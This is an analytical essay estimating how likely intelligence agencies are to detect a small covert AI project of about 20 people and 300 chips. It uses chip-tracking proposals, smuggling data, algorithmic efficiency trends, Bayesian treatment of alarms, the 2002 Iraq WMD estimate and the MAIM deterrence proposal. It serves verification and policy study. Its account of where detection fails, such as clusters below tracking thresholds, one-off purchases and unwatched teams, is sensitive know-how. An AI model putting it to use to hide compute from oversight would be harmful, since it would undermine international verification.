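Two measurements show how much AI hardware outsiders can find without secret sources. The first comes from a list of about 500 AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues compiled from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. Epoch AI compared the list's total with chip production and sales, and estimates that the list covered 10–20% of the computing power in GPU clusters in early 2025. It included 20–37% of all H100s, but only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Coverage was 43% for Meta and zero for Apple.

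This is a low share for an industry that mostly operates legally. An intelligence service could add intercepted messages, informants and confidential sales records, so it should do better against the same targets. A covert project would be harder to detect than Apple, though, because Apple has no reason to hide that it owns computing hardware.

The percentage is also almost no help in estimating how many small clusters are detected. Pilz and colleagues included only systems with at least 1% of the leading system's performance, which in March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100s. The example project, with 300, would have been too small for the list even if its location were public. The 10–20% is a share of computing power, which gives large clusters more weight. Suppose a country has one cluster of 1,000 chips and nine of 100. An agency that finds only the large one has found 53% of the chips but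 10% of the clusters.

The second measurement covers chips that people did try to hide. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects twelve cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Its median estimate for all smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

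| Estimate of all smuggled chips | H100e | Share in documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 290,000 | 97% |
| Median | 660,000 | 43% |
| High end | 1,600,000 | 18% |

These shares are less informative than they look, because dividing the documented chips by the estimated total partly reproduces a guess about the detection rate. One of the two methods behind the estimate scales up the documented cases using an assumed detection rate, with a median of about 25%. Epoch AI chose that figure partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10–80% for the rate, while a footnote gives 10–60%.

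The other method avoids this by multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each one sells. It gives a median of 700,000 H100e, of which the documented cases would be 40%. Its 90% interval runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The documented cases would be 12% of the highest figure and more than 100% of the lowest, which is possible because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China.

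Even a reliable estimate of the share of chips documented would not give the probability of detecting one project. Two of the twelve cases, one about servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and one about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e. The other ten average 3,000 each. If all the undocumented chips in the median estimate moved in operations of that average size, 126 operations would be unreported. Investigators and journalists would then have found 43% of the chips but only 12 of 138 operations, or 9%. Without the Supermicro case, the documented share of chips would fall from 43% to 21%.

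Smugglers are also easier to find than most of their customers. They trade repeatedly and have to advertise to strangers, while a research team might buy chips only once. When investigators catch a smuggler, they can often trace earlier deals. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, which is about what the example project needs. Larger orders attract more attention, and a $120 million order for 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Small deals sometimes become public too, and one of the twelve cases involved a college student with six chips, but nobody knows how many similar deals there were.

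Estimating the detection rate λ also requires the time from each purchase to its discovery, but the smuggling figures show only how much smuggling had been discovered by the time of the study. Much of that smuggling was discovered too late to stop the shipments.

### Following chips from the factory

Proposals for verifying an AI agreement mostly start with chips because buildings are easy to miss. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that governments would have to watch, compared with hundreds or thousands of data centers above 5 MW. Most of those data centers have no AI chips, and some run classified networks that no government would open to inspectors.

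There are two proposed ways to keep track of a chip after it leaves the factory. Inspectors can count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Alternatively, a chip can prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers at known locations. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. This second method requires new chips or an extra processor attached to old ones, and anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could fake its location.

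Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to their six layers of verification. They treat checking for hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips as separate from checking what declared chips are doing. A project with 300 chips is too small for their analysis.

Tracking chips from the factory works best for those not yet sold. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was around the equivalent of 22 million H100s, inferred from Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips make up about 3% of it. Inspectors would have to locate these chips from sales records, which become less reliable each time a chip changes hands. Even if they located 99.9% of the stock, they would miss the equivalent of 22,000 H100s, enough for 73 projects of 300 chips each. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the United States and China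 to locate 98.5%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking chip resales before there is any agreement. They also suggest tax incentives for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centers, which would leave fewer small clusters to check. Consumer graphics cards are a separate gap in tracking, because export rules don't generally treat them as AI chips and tracking them would intrude on many private owners. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence services would notice an attempt to pool many of these cards. A project that needed only a few would be much harder to notice.

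### How efficiency gains reduce visibility

The hardware needed for a given result falls as algorithms and training data improve. Suppose a dangerous system first requires 100,000 H100s, and the requirement then falls by a factor of r each year. The number of years until N chips are enough is

t = ln(100,000/N)/ln r

| Yearly improvement | Years to 1,000 H100e | Years to 300 H100e | Years to 8 H100e |
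|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 11.4 | 14.3 | 23.3 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The older standard figure of 3× comes from a 2024 study of the main training phase of models between 2012 and 2023, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

The 6× is the central estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the results of many tests into one capability score and assumes that the score equals k log F + b, where F is training computation and b is algorithm quality. Comparing models of different sizes within the same family gave k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate of k comes from only three families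 of Llama models, and the separate families give results from 1× to 50× a year.

MIRI estimated how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls, using the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction across levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average is 60×. The author's forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates and gave a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. At the rates in Epoch AI's interval, the requirement would fall to eight chips in 2.4 to 13.6 years.

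The 1.5× row follows from Gundlach and colleagues' figure, since a gain of less than 100 times over eleven years is at most about 1.5× a year. If most gains appear only with a lot of computation, the fast rates may stop applying as the number of chips falls. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress could depend on scale in this way, but had too little data to test this and assumed it doesn't.

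Some of the measured gains also depend on larger models that already exist. Epoch AI thinks that most of the improvement may come from better data, including text written by other models. One early small model learned from a larger model's outputs and kept 97% of its capabilities with about 3% of the computation. A small team could use this method only after someone else had built the larger model, so the table shows how soon small clusters could reproduce a known result, not how soon a small team could be the first to achieve it.

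The table assumes a fixed training time, so it overstates the agency's chances of detecting a project that trains for longer on fewer chips. A run that lasts three years instead of three months needs a twelfth of the chips. Because the number needed falls threefold each year, this brings every date in the table forward by 2.3 years.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander argues that an agreement between countries that expect each other to cheat becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He wants the agreement to achieve its aims before then, and he thinks it has up to a few decades.

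That is much longer than most of the periods in the table, but an agreement that restricted research would also slow the gains. If research effort fell to 10% of its earlier level (the top of Scher's range) and progress slowed in proportion, the 8.6 years at 3× would become 86 years. Progress would probably slow less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. The delay also depends on whether governments can stop research into algorithms, much of which can be done on the clusters they are least able to find.

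## An estimate for a small AI project, worked through

The most detailed published estimate of what a covert AI project could hide is probably in a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, but it concerns a government with more than a million chips. The AI Futures Project released this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, and the supplement estimates how much hardware China could keep out of the deal. An analyst has to build an estimate for a project with 20 people and 300 chips from the weapons programs and a number of assumptions.

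### A covert project with a million chips

The supplement assumes that China diverts chips competently, starting one year before the deal, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. It estimates that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, 5,000 times the hardware of the example project.

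Most of the search for hidden chips in Plan A relies on sales records. Hamamoto (2026) summarises the steps in *What Is AI 2040?*. First, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100e declare their purchases. Within a year, governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, which is about 2,800 H100e. They still can't trace about 1% of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners took old chips out of use. Half of the untraced chips later turn up in data centers that satellites have photographed, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest. Astral Codex Ten puts the share of chips the two countries could locate at 98.5%, which implies a slightly larger hidden share.

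A team with 300 chips is far below the 2,800 limit, so this search might never reach it. The team would own about 0.0001% of the world's compute, roughly a thousandth of the supplement's low figure.

The supplement also estimates how much hardware China could acquire, given that the United States has no unambiguous evidence, whereas for the small team the hardware is known and the chance of detection has to be estimated. The figure of 1.5 million H100e also doesn't account for detection after the diversion, when the chips are running and people are working with them. One author said that other countries would very likely detect a project with about 500,000 H100e, the size of the one in the scenario, but was less sure of this without new technology, such as lie detectors and ways to check what a data center computes without exposing its secrets. Several members of the writing team had different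 intuitions about covert projects, and they remain substantially uncertain.

The searchers also have more time in the scenario than they would with a small team. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that China would need more than a decade to turn its hidden compute into a decisive advantage. Larger weapons programs were confirmed at a rate of 0.125 a year, and even at that rate the chance of detection over ten years is 71%. But the ten-year estimate assumes that compute is the main limit on progress. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that Plan A largely discounts the possibility that a small laboratory finds a new low-compute method. The commenter mostly agreed with this, reasoning that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but called it an important crux. If Byrnes is right about brain-like algorithms, a small team might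 need only a few years.

### The part that depends on staff

The seven confirmations of larger weapons programs in 56 years are the best available starting point. If those programs had about 1,000 people each, the detection rate for a team of 20 is

λ(20) = 0.125 × (20/1,000)^α

where α is the scaling exponent. The historical data are compatible with any value from 0 to 1.

| Scaling exponent α | Detection rate per year | Chance within three years |
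|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 5.2% |
| 0 | 0.125 | 31% |

The highest chance is about 40 times the lowest, although all three estimates use the same historical rate, team size and duration. An exponent of 0 gives the same rate as the small weapons teams' record, though neither of the two confirmed teams resembled a quiet research group.

The staff size of 1,000 is a round number for programs that ranged from hundreds of people to more than 100,000. The choice of number doesn't affect the estimate if α is 0. If α is 1 and the typical program had 10,000 people rather than 1,000, the three-year chance of detection falls from 0.7% to less than 0.1%.

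### Hardware and communications

Chips can also expose an AI project, a risk the weapons programs didn't face. For 300 H100s, the low, middle and high estimates of the rate of detection through the chips are 0.002, 0.01 and 0.06 a year.

- The low rate assumes that only an accident would expose the cluster, since Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find nothing distinctive outside a building with 100 H100e, and only ordinary cooling equipment outside one with 1,000.
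- The middle rate is a third of what the smuggling cases suggest, which is roughly 9% of operations in three years or 0.03 a year, because a research team can buy once and doesn't have to advertise.
- The high rate assumes an agreement under which owners must register even small clusters, and inspectors who compare sales records with the register find one in seventeen of the unregistered clusters each year.

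The low and middle rates seem closer to the present situation. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that intelligence agencies develop and deploy their own means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests that the existing means fall short. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that agencies may have abilities that don't appear in open research. Koopmanschap and Barten's own finding that outsiders can mostly detect facilities down to 10,000 H100e rests on a single analysis.

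The third channel is intercepted communications. Scher and Thiergart suggest that agencies looking for AI compute might intercept the communications of AI developers, data centers and chip producers. A new team in an institute with no obvious purpose could be outside all of these groups. The rates for this channel are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 a year, and are based on less evidence than the hardware rates.

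- The low rate assumes that no agency has a file on anyone in the team, so an interception would have to be a coincidence.
- The middle rate assumes that an agency has a file on at least one member, looks closely at that person once in twenty years on average, and identifies the project in one look out of five.
- The high rate assumes that the team includes a well-known scientist whom the agency examines every four years, with the same one-in-five chance of success.

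### Adding the channels together

If the channels are independent, their rates add. The low case uses an exponent of 1 and the lowest rate for each of the other channels. The middle case uses 0.5 and the middle rates, and the high case uses 0 and the highest rates.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rate per year | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 0.125 |
| Hardware rate | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
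| Communications rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total rate | 0.0055 | 0.038 | 0.235 |
| Chance within one year | 0.5% | 3.7% | 21% |
| Chance within three years | 1.6% | 11% | 51% |
| Chance within five years | 2.7% | 17% | 69% |

The chance of finding the project within three years therefore ranges from about 2% to 50%. Just over half of the difference between the low and high total rates comes from the exponent, about a quarter from hardware, and the rest from communications. If a government needs a year to respond, it must find a three-year project within the first two years, and the middle estimate falls from 11% to 7%.

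The totals count some evidence twice. Photographs, purchases and intercepted messages helped expose some of the weapons programs, so the historical rate already includes part of what the other two channels add. If people accounted for only half of the historical rate, the middle estimate would be 8%.

The assumption that the channels are independent matters less, at least when the rates are low. Suppose that half of all teams are careful, with every rate at a fifth of its stated value, and the other half are careless, with every rate at 1.8 times that value. The average rates are unchanged, and the middle estimate falls only from 10.7% to 10.3%. The high estimate falls more, from 51% to 43%.

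The same rates can describe both a state project and an independent group. A state can supply its own chips and protect its project's communications, so the low rates for those two channels suit it better. With an exponent of 0.5, this gives a 6% chance of detection within three years. The high rates suit an independent group that includes a well-known scientist and has to buy its chips while an agreement is in force, and they give 32%. This comparison probably understates the difference, because it leaves out the state's vetting and counterintelligence. But foreign services may watch a rival state's researchers more closely than a group they have never heard of, which would bring the two figures closer.

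### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input from the middle case. The two values for the rate of larger programs are the ends of the 95% interval for seven confirmations in 56 years.

| Input | Middle value | Values tried | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling exponent | 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 7% and 35% |
| Hardware rate | 0.01 | 0.002 and 0.06 | 9% and 23% |
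| Duration | 3 years | 1 and 5 years | 4% and 17% (over the whole project) |
| Communications rate | 0.01 | 0.001 and 0.05 | 8% and 21% |
| Rate for larger programs | 0.125 | 0.05 and 0.26 | 8% and 16% |
| Staff of larger programs | 1,000 | 10,000 and 300 | 7% and 15% |
| Team size | 20 | 10 and 40 | 9% and 13% |

The result is most sensitive to the exponent, α, and least sensitive to the team's size. The exponent applies to the full drop from 1,000 people to 20, a factor of 50, while the team sizes tried differ by only a factor of four. An analyst who isn't sure whether 20 or 40 people know about the project can therefore ignore the question until somebody has a better estimate of α.

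The order of the rows depends partly on how wide a range each input gets. The exponent's range is as wide as the data allow, but the hardware range is a judgment, and someone with more confidence in chip tracking would widen it. To match the effect of setting the exponent to 0, the hardware rate would have to reach about 0.12 a year, which means finding an average 300-chip cluster after about eight and a half years. That seems possible under a strict agreement, but not under today's arrangements.

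If researchers could show that the exponent α lies between 0.25 and 0.75, the range in the first row would shrink from 7–35% to 8–18%. To do that, they would need more histories of small teams, including teams that nobody found at the time.

### Simulating the uncertain inputs

Changing one input at a time leaves out cases where several inputs differ from their middle values at once. The low and high columns of the earlier table cover only cases where every input is at its extreme. A simulation can cover the cases in between. The analyst chooses a range for each uncertain input and how likely each part of that range is. A computer then draws a random value for each input and calculates the chance of detection. Repeating this many thousands of times shows how likely each result is, given the analyst's assumptions.

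Suppose α is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the hardware and communications rates lie between their low and high values. Both ranges of rates are wide, so it makes sense to draw the rates on a logarithmic scale, where a rate is as likely to fall between 0.005 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.02. With independent draws, the median three-year chance of detection is about 15% and the mean is 16%. Nine out of ten results fall between 4% and 33%.

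The median is higher than the middle case's 11%, even though the inputs have about the same midpoints in both. In seven out of eight draws, at least one of the three rates is above its midpoint, and one high rate is enough to make detection fairly likely. For the same reason, combining the most plausible value of each input may not give the most plausible result.

Drawing the three rates independently also makes the results look more certain than they should. The rates may well rise and fall together, since they all depend on how careful the team is. If they are perfectly correlated, the median drops to 10%, the mean stays at about 15%, and nine out of ten results fall between 2% and 44%.

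The mean can be much further above the median when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. For example, the leak rate per person from the small weapons teams is roughly a thousand times Grimes's lowest figure. Suppose an analyst draws rates from between those two, treating them as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and counts only leaks by the 20 members. The median chance of exposure within three years is then about 0.8%. The mean is 3.4%, more than four times as high, because the chance can't fall below zero but rises to 22% at the top of the range. The highest tenth of the draws accounts for almost half of the mean.

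Whether to use the mean or the median depends on the decision. A government that wants to know its overall chance of catching one particular project should use the mean, since it has to allow for the possibility that the rate is high. But the mean depends heavily on where the analyst sets the top of the range. If the analyst rejects the weapons teams as a guide and sets the top at Grimes's highest rate instead, the mean falls from 3.4% to 0.35%, and the median from 0.8% to 0.2%.

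Estimates of chip smuggling already come in this form. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate is also lopsided, with a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve, the mean is about 750,000. This is only modestly above the median because the interval spans a factor of less than six, compared with about a thousand for leaks per person.

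## What an alarm or its absence tells an agency

The estimates so far assume that a project exists and give the chance of finding it. But a government usually wants to know how likely it is that a covert project exists, given that its intelligence service has found nothing or has found something odd.

### What finding nothing is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, answers this. Suppose an agency thinks a project exists with probability π before it searches, and that the search would find an existing project with probability p. The search can come up empty in two ways. Either a project exists and the search misses it, which has probability π(1 − p), or no project exists, which has probability 1 − π. Dividing the first of these by their sum gives

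P(project exists, given that the search found nothing) = π(1 − p)/(1 − πp)

If π is 10% and a search finds 90% of projects, the probability that a project exists after the search finds nothing is 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. If the search finds only 6%, the earlier figure for a small state project, that probability is 0.094/0.994, or about 9.5%.

| Chance that the search finds a project | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
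|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9.5% | 48% |
| 11% | 9.0% | 47% |
| 51% | 5.2% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

The first three rows use the earlier estimates for a team of 20 with 300 chips. In the first two rows, analysts who disagreed before the search will disagree almost as much after it.

The 1% is too low for a project that is under way now. A search that needs three years to reach a 90% chance of detection has had less time to find a project that started last spring. Suppose the project is equally likely to have started at any time in the past three years. At a constant detection rate, the search would have had only a 61% chance of finding it by now, so finding nothing lowers the probability of a project from 10% to about 4%.

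The agency may also not know how good its search is. If a 90% and a 6% chance of detecting a project are equally plausible, the average chance of a miss is 52%, and the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a project to 5.5%. If a project exists despite the absence of an alarm, the odds are about nine to one that the search had only a 6% chance of detecting it.

Finding nothing should never make an agency more suspicious, however weak the search, as long as a real project is more likely than an innocent group to set off an alarm. If concealment were perfect, the probability would stay at 10%. An agency should become more suspicious if it observes that a well-known scientist has suddenly stopped publishing, because this happens less often to scientists with nothing to hide.

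### How many alarms are real

Suppose 10,000 groups around the world have the people and chips for a covert project, and five of them are running one. An agency's screening method flags 50% of the real projects and 1% of the innocent groups. On average, it will flag 2.5 real projects and about 100 innocent groups, so 2.4% of the alarms are real. If two analysts need three months to investigate each alarm, the agency will spend about 51 analyst-years to confirm two or three projects.

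Working in odds gives the same result. Before screening, the odds that any given group is running a project are about 1 to 2,000. An alarm is 50 times as likely for a real project as for an innocent group, so it raises the odds to 1 to 40. To be 80% sure, the agency needs odds of 4 to 1, which requires evidence 8,000 times as likely if the project is real as if it isn't. Information from a credible member of the team might be that strong, but a purchase of 300 chips can't be, because many innocent groups buy chips.

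An agency can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a group, but it will then miss more projects. The next table assumes that every group gets a suspicion score, and that the scores of innocent groups and of real projects follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to produce the 50% and 1% above.

| False-alarm rate | Real projects flagged, out of 5 | Innocent groups flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
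|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 100 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 1 | 29% |

None of the thresholds in the table lets an agency detect most of the projects while keeping most of its alarms correct. To do both, the agency needs better evidence, which moves the two curves further apart.

Screening in stages reduces the workload. If the agency applies a second, independent test of the same quality to the 102 flagged groups, about one innocent group and 1.25 real projects remain, so 56% of the remaining alarms are real. But together the two tests miss three quarters of the real projects. The tests also may not be independent, since a company with a valuable trade secret might look suspicious on both.

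The probability an agency should require before acting depends on the action it is considering. Let E be the harm from acting against an innocent group and M the harm from leaving a real project alone. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the project is real exceeds E/(E + M). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a mistaken inquiry, the agency should look into anything above 1%, including an alarm that implies a 2.4% probability. If a mistaken airstrike would be as harmful as a miss, the probability must exceed 50% to justify a strike.

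### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

US intelligence agencies badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, then overestimated its weapons programs in October 2002, five months before the United States invaded. In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), they judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and probably 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. Most of the agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

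After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for these weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the president on what had gone wrong, compares the group's findings with the estimate. In 1991, Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. The group found no stockpiles of biological weapons and no mobile plants for making them. The agencies had been right about little except that Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the United Nations allowed.

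The nuclear judgment rested mainly on aluminum tubes that Iraq began trying to buy in 2001. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had more nuclear expertise, thought they were for rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's rocket analysts had told the CIA that the specifications were too strict for rockets, but they hadn't checked those of the Iraqi rocket or the Italian one it copied.

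The CIA argued that the tubes could work in centrifuges. That addresses only how likely the purchase was if Iraq had a nuclear program. The analysts also needed to ask how likely it was if Iraq had none, and a country that builds rockets from such tubes will probably buy them anyway. Suppose Iraq had an 80% chance of buying the tubes with a program and a 60% chance without one. An analyst who had put the probability of a program at 30% should then have raised it to 36%, which is too small an increase to justify calling the tubes "compelling evidence", as most agencies did. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story. But Iraq would have said the same with or without a program, so the statement was not evidence of one.

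The miss before 1991 had a lot to do with this, because analysts in 2002 worried about another surprise like it. According to the WMD Commission, they came to treat missing evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons. Sensors that pick up physical traces of weapons work had produced more than 1,000 reports since June 2000. None contained a definitive sign of such weapons, and the reports played little part in the estimate. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

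The agencies also listed how confident they were in their main judgments, and Congressman Peter King put the list into the Congressional Record in *Key Judgments* (2003). One of their high-confidence judgments was "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs." An agency can't know that its search missed something unless other evidence shows that there was something to find.

An alarm can also result from an agency looking more closely. In the chemical estimate, analysts saw more and more tanker trucks of a type that had once carried chemical weapons, and concluded that Iraq had restarted production. But the United States had greatly expanded its satellite coverage of suspect sites in March 2002, the same month the new activity seemed to begin. If trucks visit a depot one day in five, 20 photographs will show about 4 visits and 50 photographs about 10, with no change at the depot.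 Likewise, an agency that starts checking chip sales more thoroughly will find more odd purchases, whether or not anyone has started a covert project.

The analysts then based each conclusion on the one before. They took the trucks as a sign of chemical weapons, concluded from the number of trucks that the army already had these weapons, and concluded from this that Iraq had produced them recently. If an analyst is 70% sure of each of three such steps, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are right is only 34%. A senior chemical analyst said he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical program, until reports of mobile biological plants changed their minds. Nearly all of those reports came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made them up.

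It was reasonable to suspect Iraq, as the WMD Commission accepts. Iraq had used chemical weapons and lied about its programs, and only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to give them up. If an analyst had thought it 70% likely that Iraq had active programs, and a search with a 50% chance of finding them had found nothing, the analyst should still have thought them 54% likely. The agencies could have reported that Iraq probably had such weapons, but that this was mostly a guess based on its history. Judge Laurence Silberman, who co-chaired the commission, complained in PBS's *Inaccurate Intelligence* that the agencies never told policymakers how little they knew.

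The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest. It suspected that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, but in its dissent it called the evidence inadequate and refused to predict when Iraq would finish work that the bureau did not see happening. It also noticed that Iraq had been unusually careless about secrecy when it tried to buy aluminum tubes.

People still disagree about how much politics contributed. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argues that the unclassified US assessments were fairly reasonable until the October 2002 estimate, and that long-standing bad habits do not easily explain such a sudden shift. It thinks the shift suggests, but does not prove, undue influence from policymakers, and points to the vice president's repeated visits to the CIA. If so, what a government wants to hear can change its agency's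 threshold for raising an alarm.

### Several projects at once

An agency that is very likely to find any given project may still be unlikely to find all of them. If ten projects exist and the agency has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding all ten and a 65% chance of missing at least one. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, it would need a 99% chance of finding each, and with a hundred projects it would need 99.9%.

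If the projects share a weakness, or the agency has a blind spot, the chance that at least one project escapes detection changes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agency's methods work on all ten projects and a 10% chance that they work on none. The agency still misses one project on average, but the chance that at least one escapes is now only 10%, and in that case all ten escape.

If a weak search gives an agency a 6% chance of finding each of ten projects, the agency has a 46% chance of finding at least one. A government could easily announce a success while nine other projects continued.

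Finding one project should also raise the agency's estimate of how many others there are, because a discovery is more likely when there are many projects. Suppose the agency starts with a 50% chance that there are no projects, 25% that there is one, 12.5% that there are two, and so on, halving each time. Its search has an 11% chance of finding each project. If it finds nothing, it should expect 0.8 hidden projects on average, and if it finds one, it should expect 1.6 others still hidden.

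Low hardware requirements make these problems worse. If one in a thousand of the tens of thousands of actors Byrnes has in mind tried to build a superintelligence, there would be dozens of projects. More innocent groups would also look like possible violators. If the 10,000 candidates in the earlier example became a million and still only five were real projects, the share of alarms that point to real projects would fall from 2.4% to 0.025%. If the number of real projects grew in proportion, the share would stay at 2.4%, but the agency would have more than 10,000 alarms to investigate.

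How much one undetected project matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If a single project could build a dangerous superintelligence, the 65% chance that at least one escapes detection is the main concern. But an agreement meant to slow the whole field down succeeds if agencies find nine projects out of ten.

### Threatening to sabotage what a rival builds

An error does the most harm when a government responds to an alarm with force. The proposal for mutual sabotage mentioned earlier, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*, depends on such decisions. They expect that no major power would let a rival gain complete dominance through AI or risk losing control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threats would escalate from espionage and covert sabotage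 to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and, in the worst case, wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the necessary spying is fairly easy because most AI companies have poor security. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies alone or attack a data center that only runs consumer services. AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets.

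Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, replied in AI Frontiers that the two sides would often misread each other. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a powerful new model design, because chips and data centers reveal little about better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its US competitors.

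Arnold also objects that a breakthrough might come faster than a rival could recognise it and respond. Agencies would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites, and the AI inspectors that could help don't exist yet. Espionage can provoke the other side, especially since a spy who monitors a project can also steal from it. He worries most about a spiral in which each side fears an attack and therefore attacks first.

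Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to Arnold in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to sabotage each other with or without their proposal. They argue that agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and verification would at least make the temptation less dangerous. In reply to a different critic, they add that most projections give months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

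Their reply is convincing about where the danger comes from, but it doesn't make a rival's project easier to detect. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that great powers would recognise when a rival was about to reach superintelligence.

The size of the project makes a big difference. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily. Suppose a rival has 20 such sites, two of which are running a forbidden project, and an agency flags 90% of the sites that are running one and 5% of those that aren't. Two thirds of its alarms would be correct. That may be enough to justify a diplomatic protest or a demand for an inspection, but perhaps not a missile strike.

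The same policy could go badly wrong for small projects. If a government believes that missing a superintelligence project is 99 times as bad as attacking an innocent group, then under the formula that weighs these two errors, it should attack at any probability above 1%. With the alarms from the earlier example, it would attack about 40 innocent groups for every real project, many of them in countries that could retaliate. A mistaken attack would then be much worse than the formula assumed. The gradual steps that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would help, because a government could answer a weak alarm with a question or an inspection request. But a state with no project may be unable to prove it. Iraq couldn't convince the CIA that its tubes were for rockets, even though it had declared the rockets years earlier.

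## Objections to estimates of this kind

The estimate of an 11% chance of finding a team of 20 with 300 chips within three years rests on four premises:

1. Covert weapons programs are similar enough to covert AI projects to supply a base rate.
2. Services will find projects in future at about the rate at which they found programs in the past.
3. Neither the decision to start a project nor the way it runs depends on how hard anyone is looking.
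4. The person making the estimate knows roughly what intelligence services can do.

All four are doubtful, but they don't all push the estimate in the same direction or by the same amount.

### Whether weapons programs are a fair comparison

The historical detection rate may mostly reflect how visible reactors and factories are. Satellites photographed South Africa's nuclear test site, and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin left chemical traces. A nuclear program needs uranium or plutonium, a plant to make it, and often a test, but software needs none of these.

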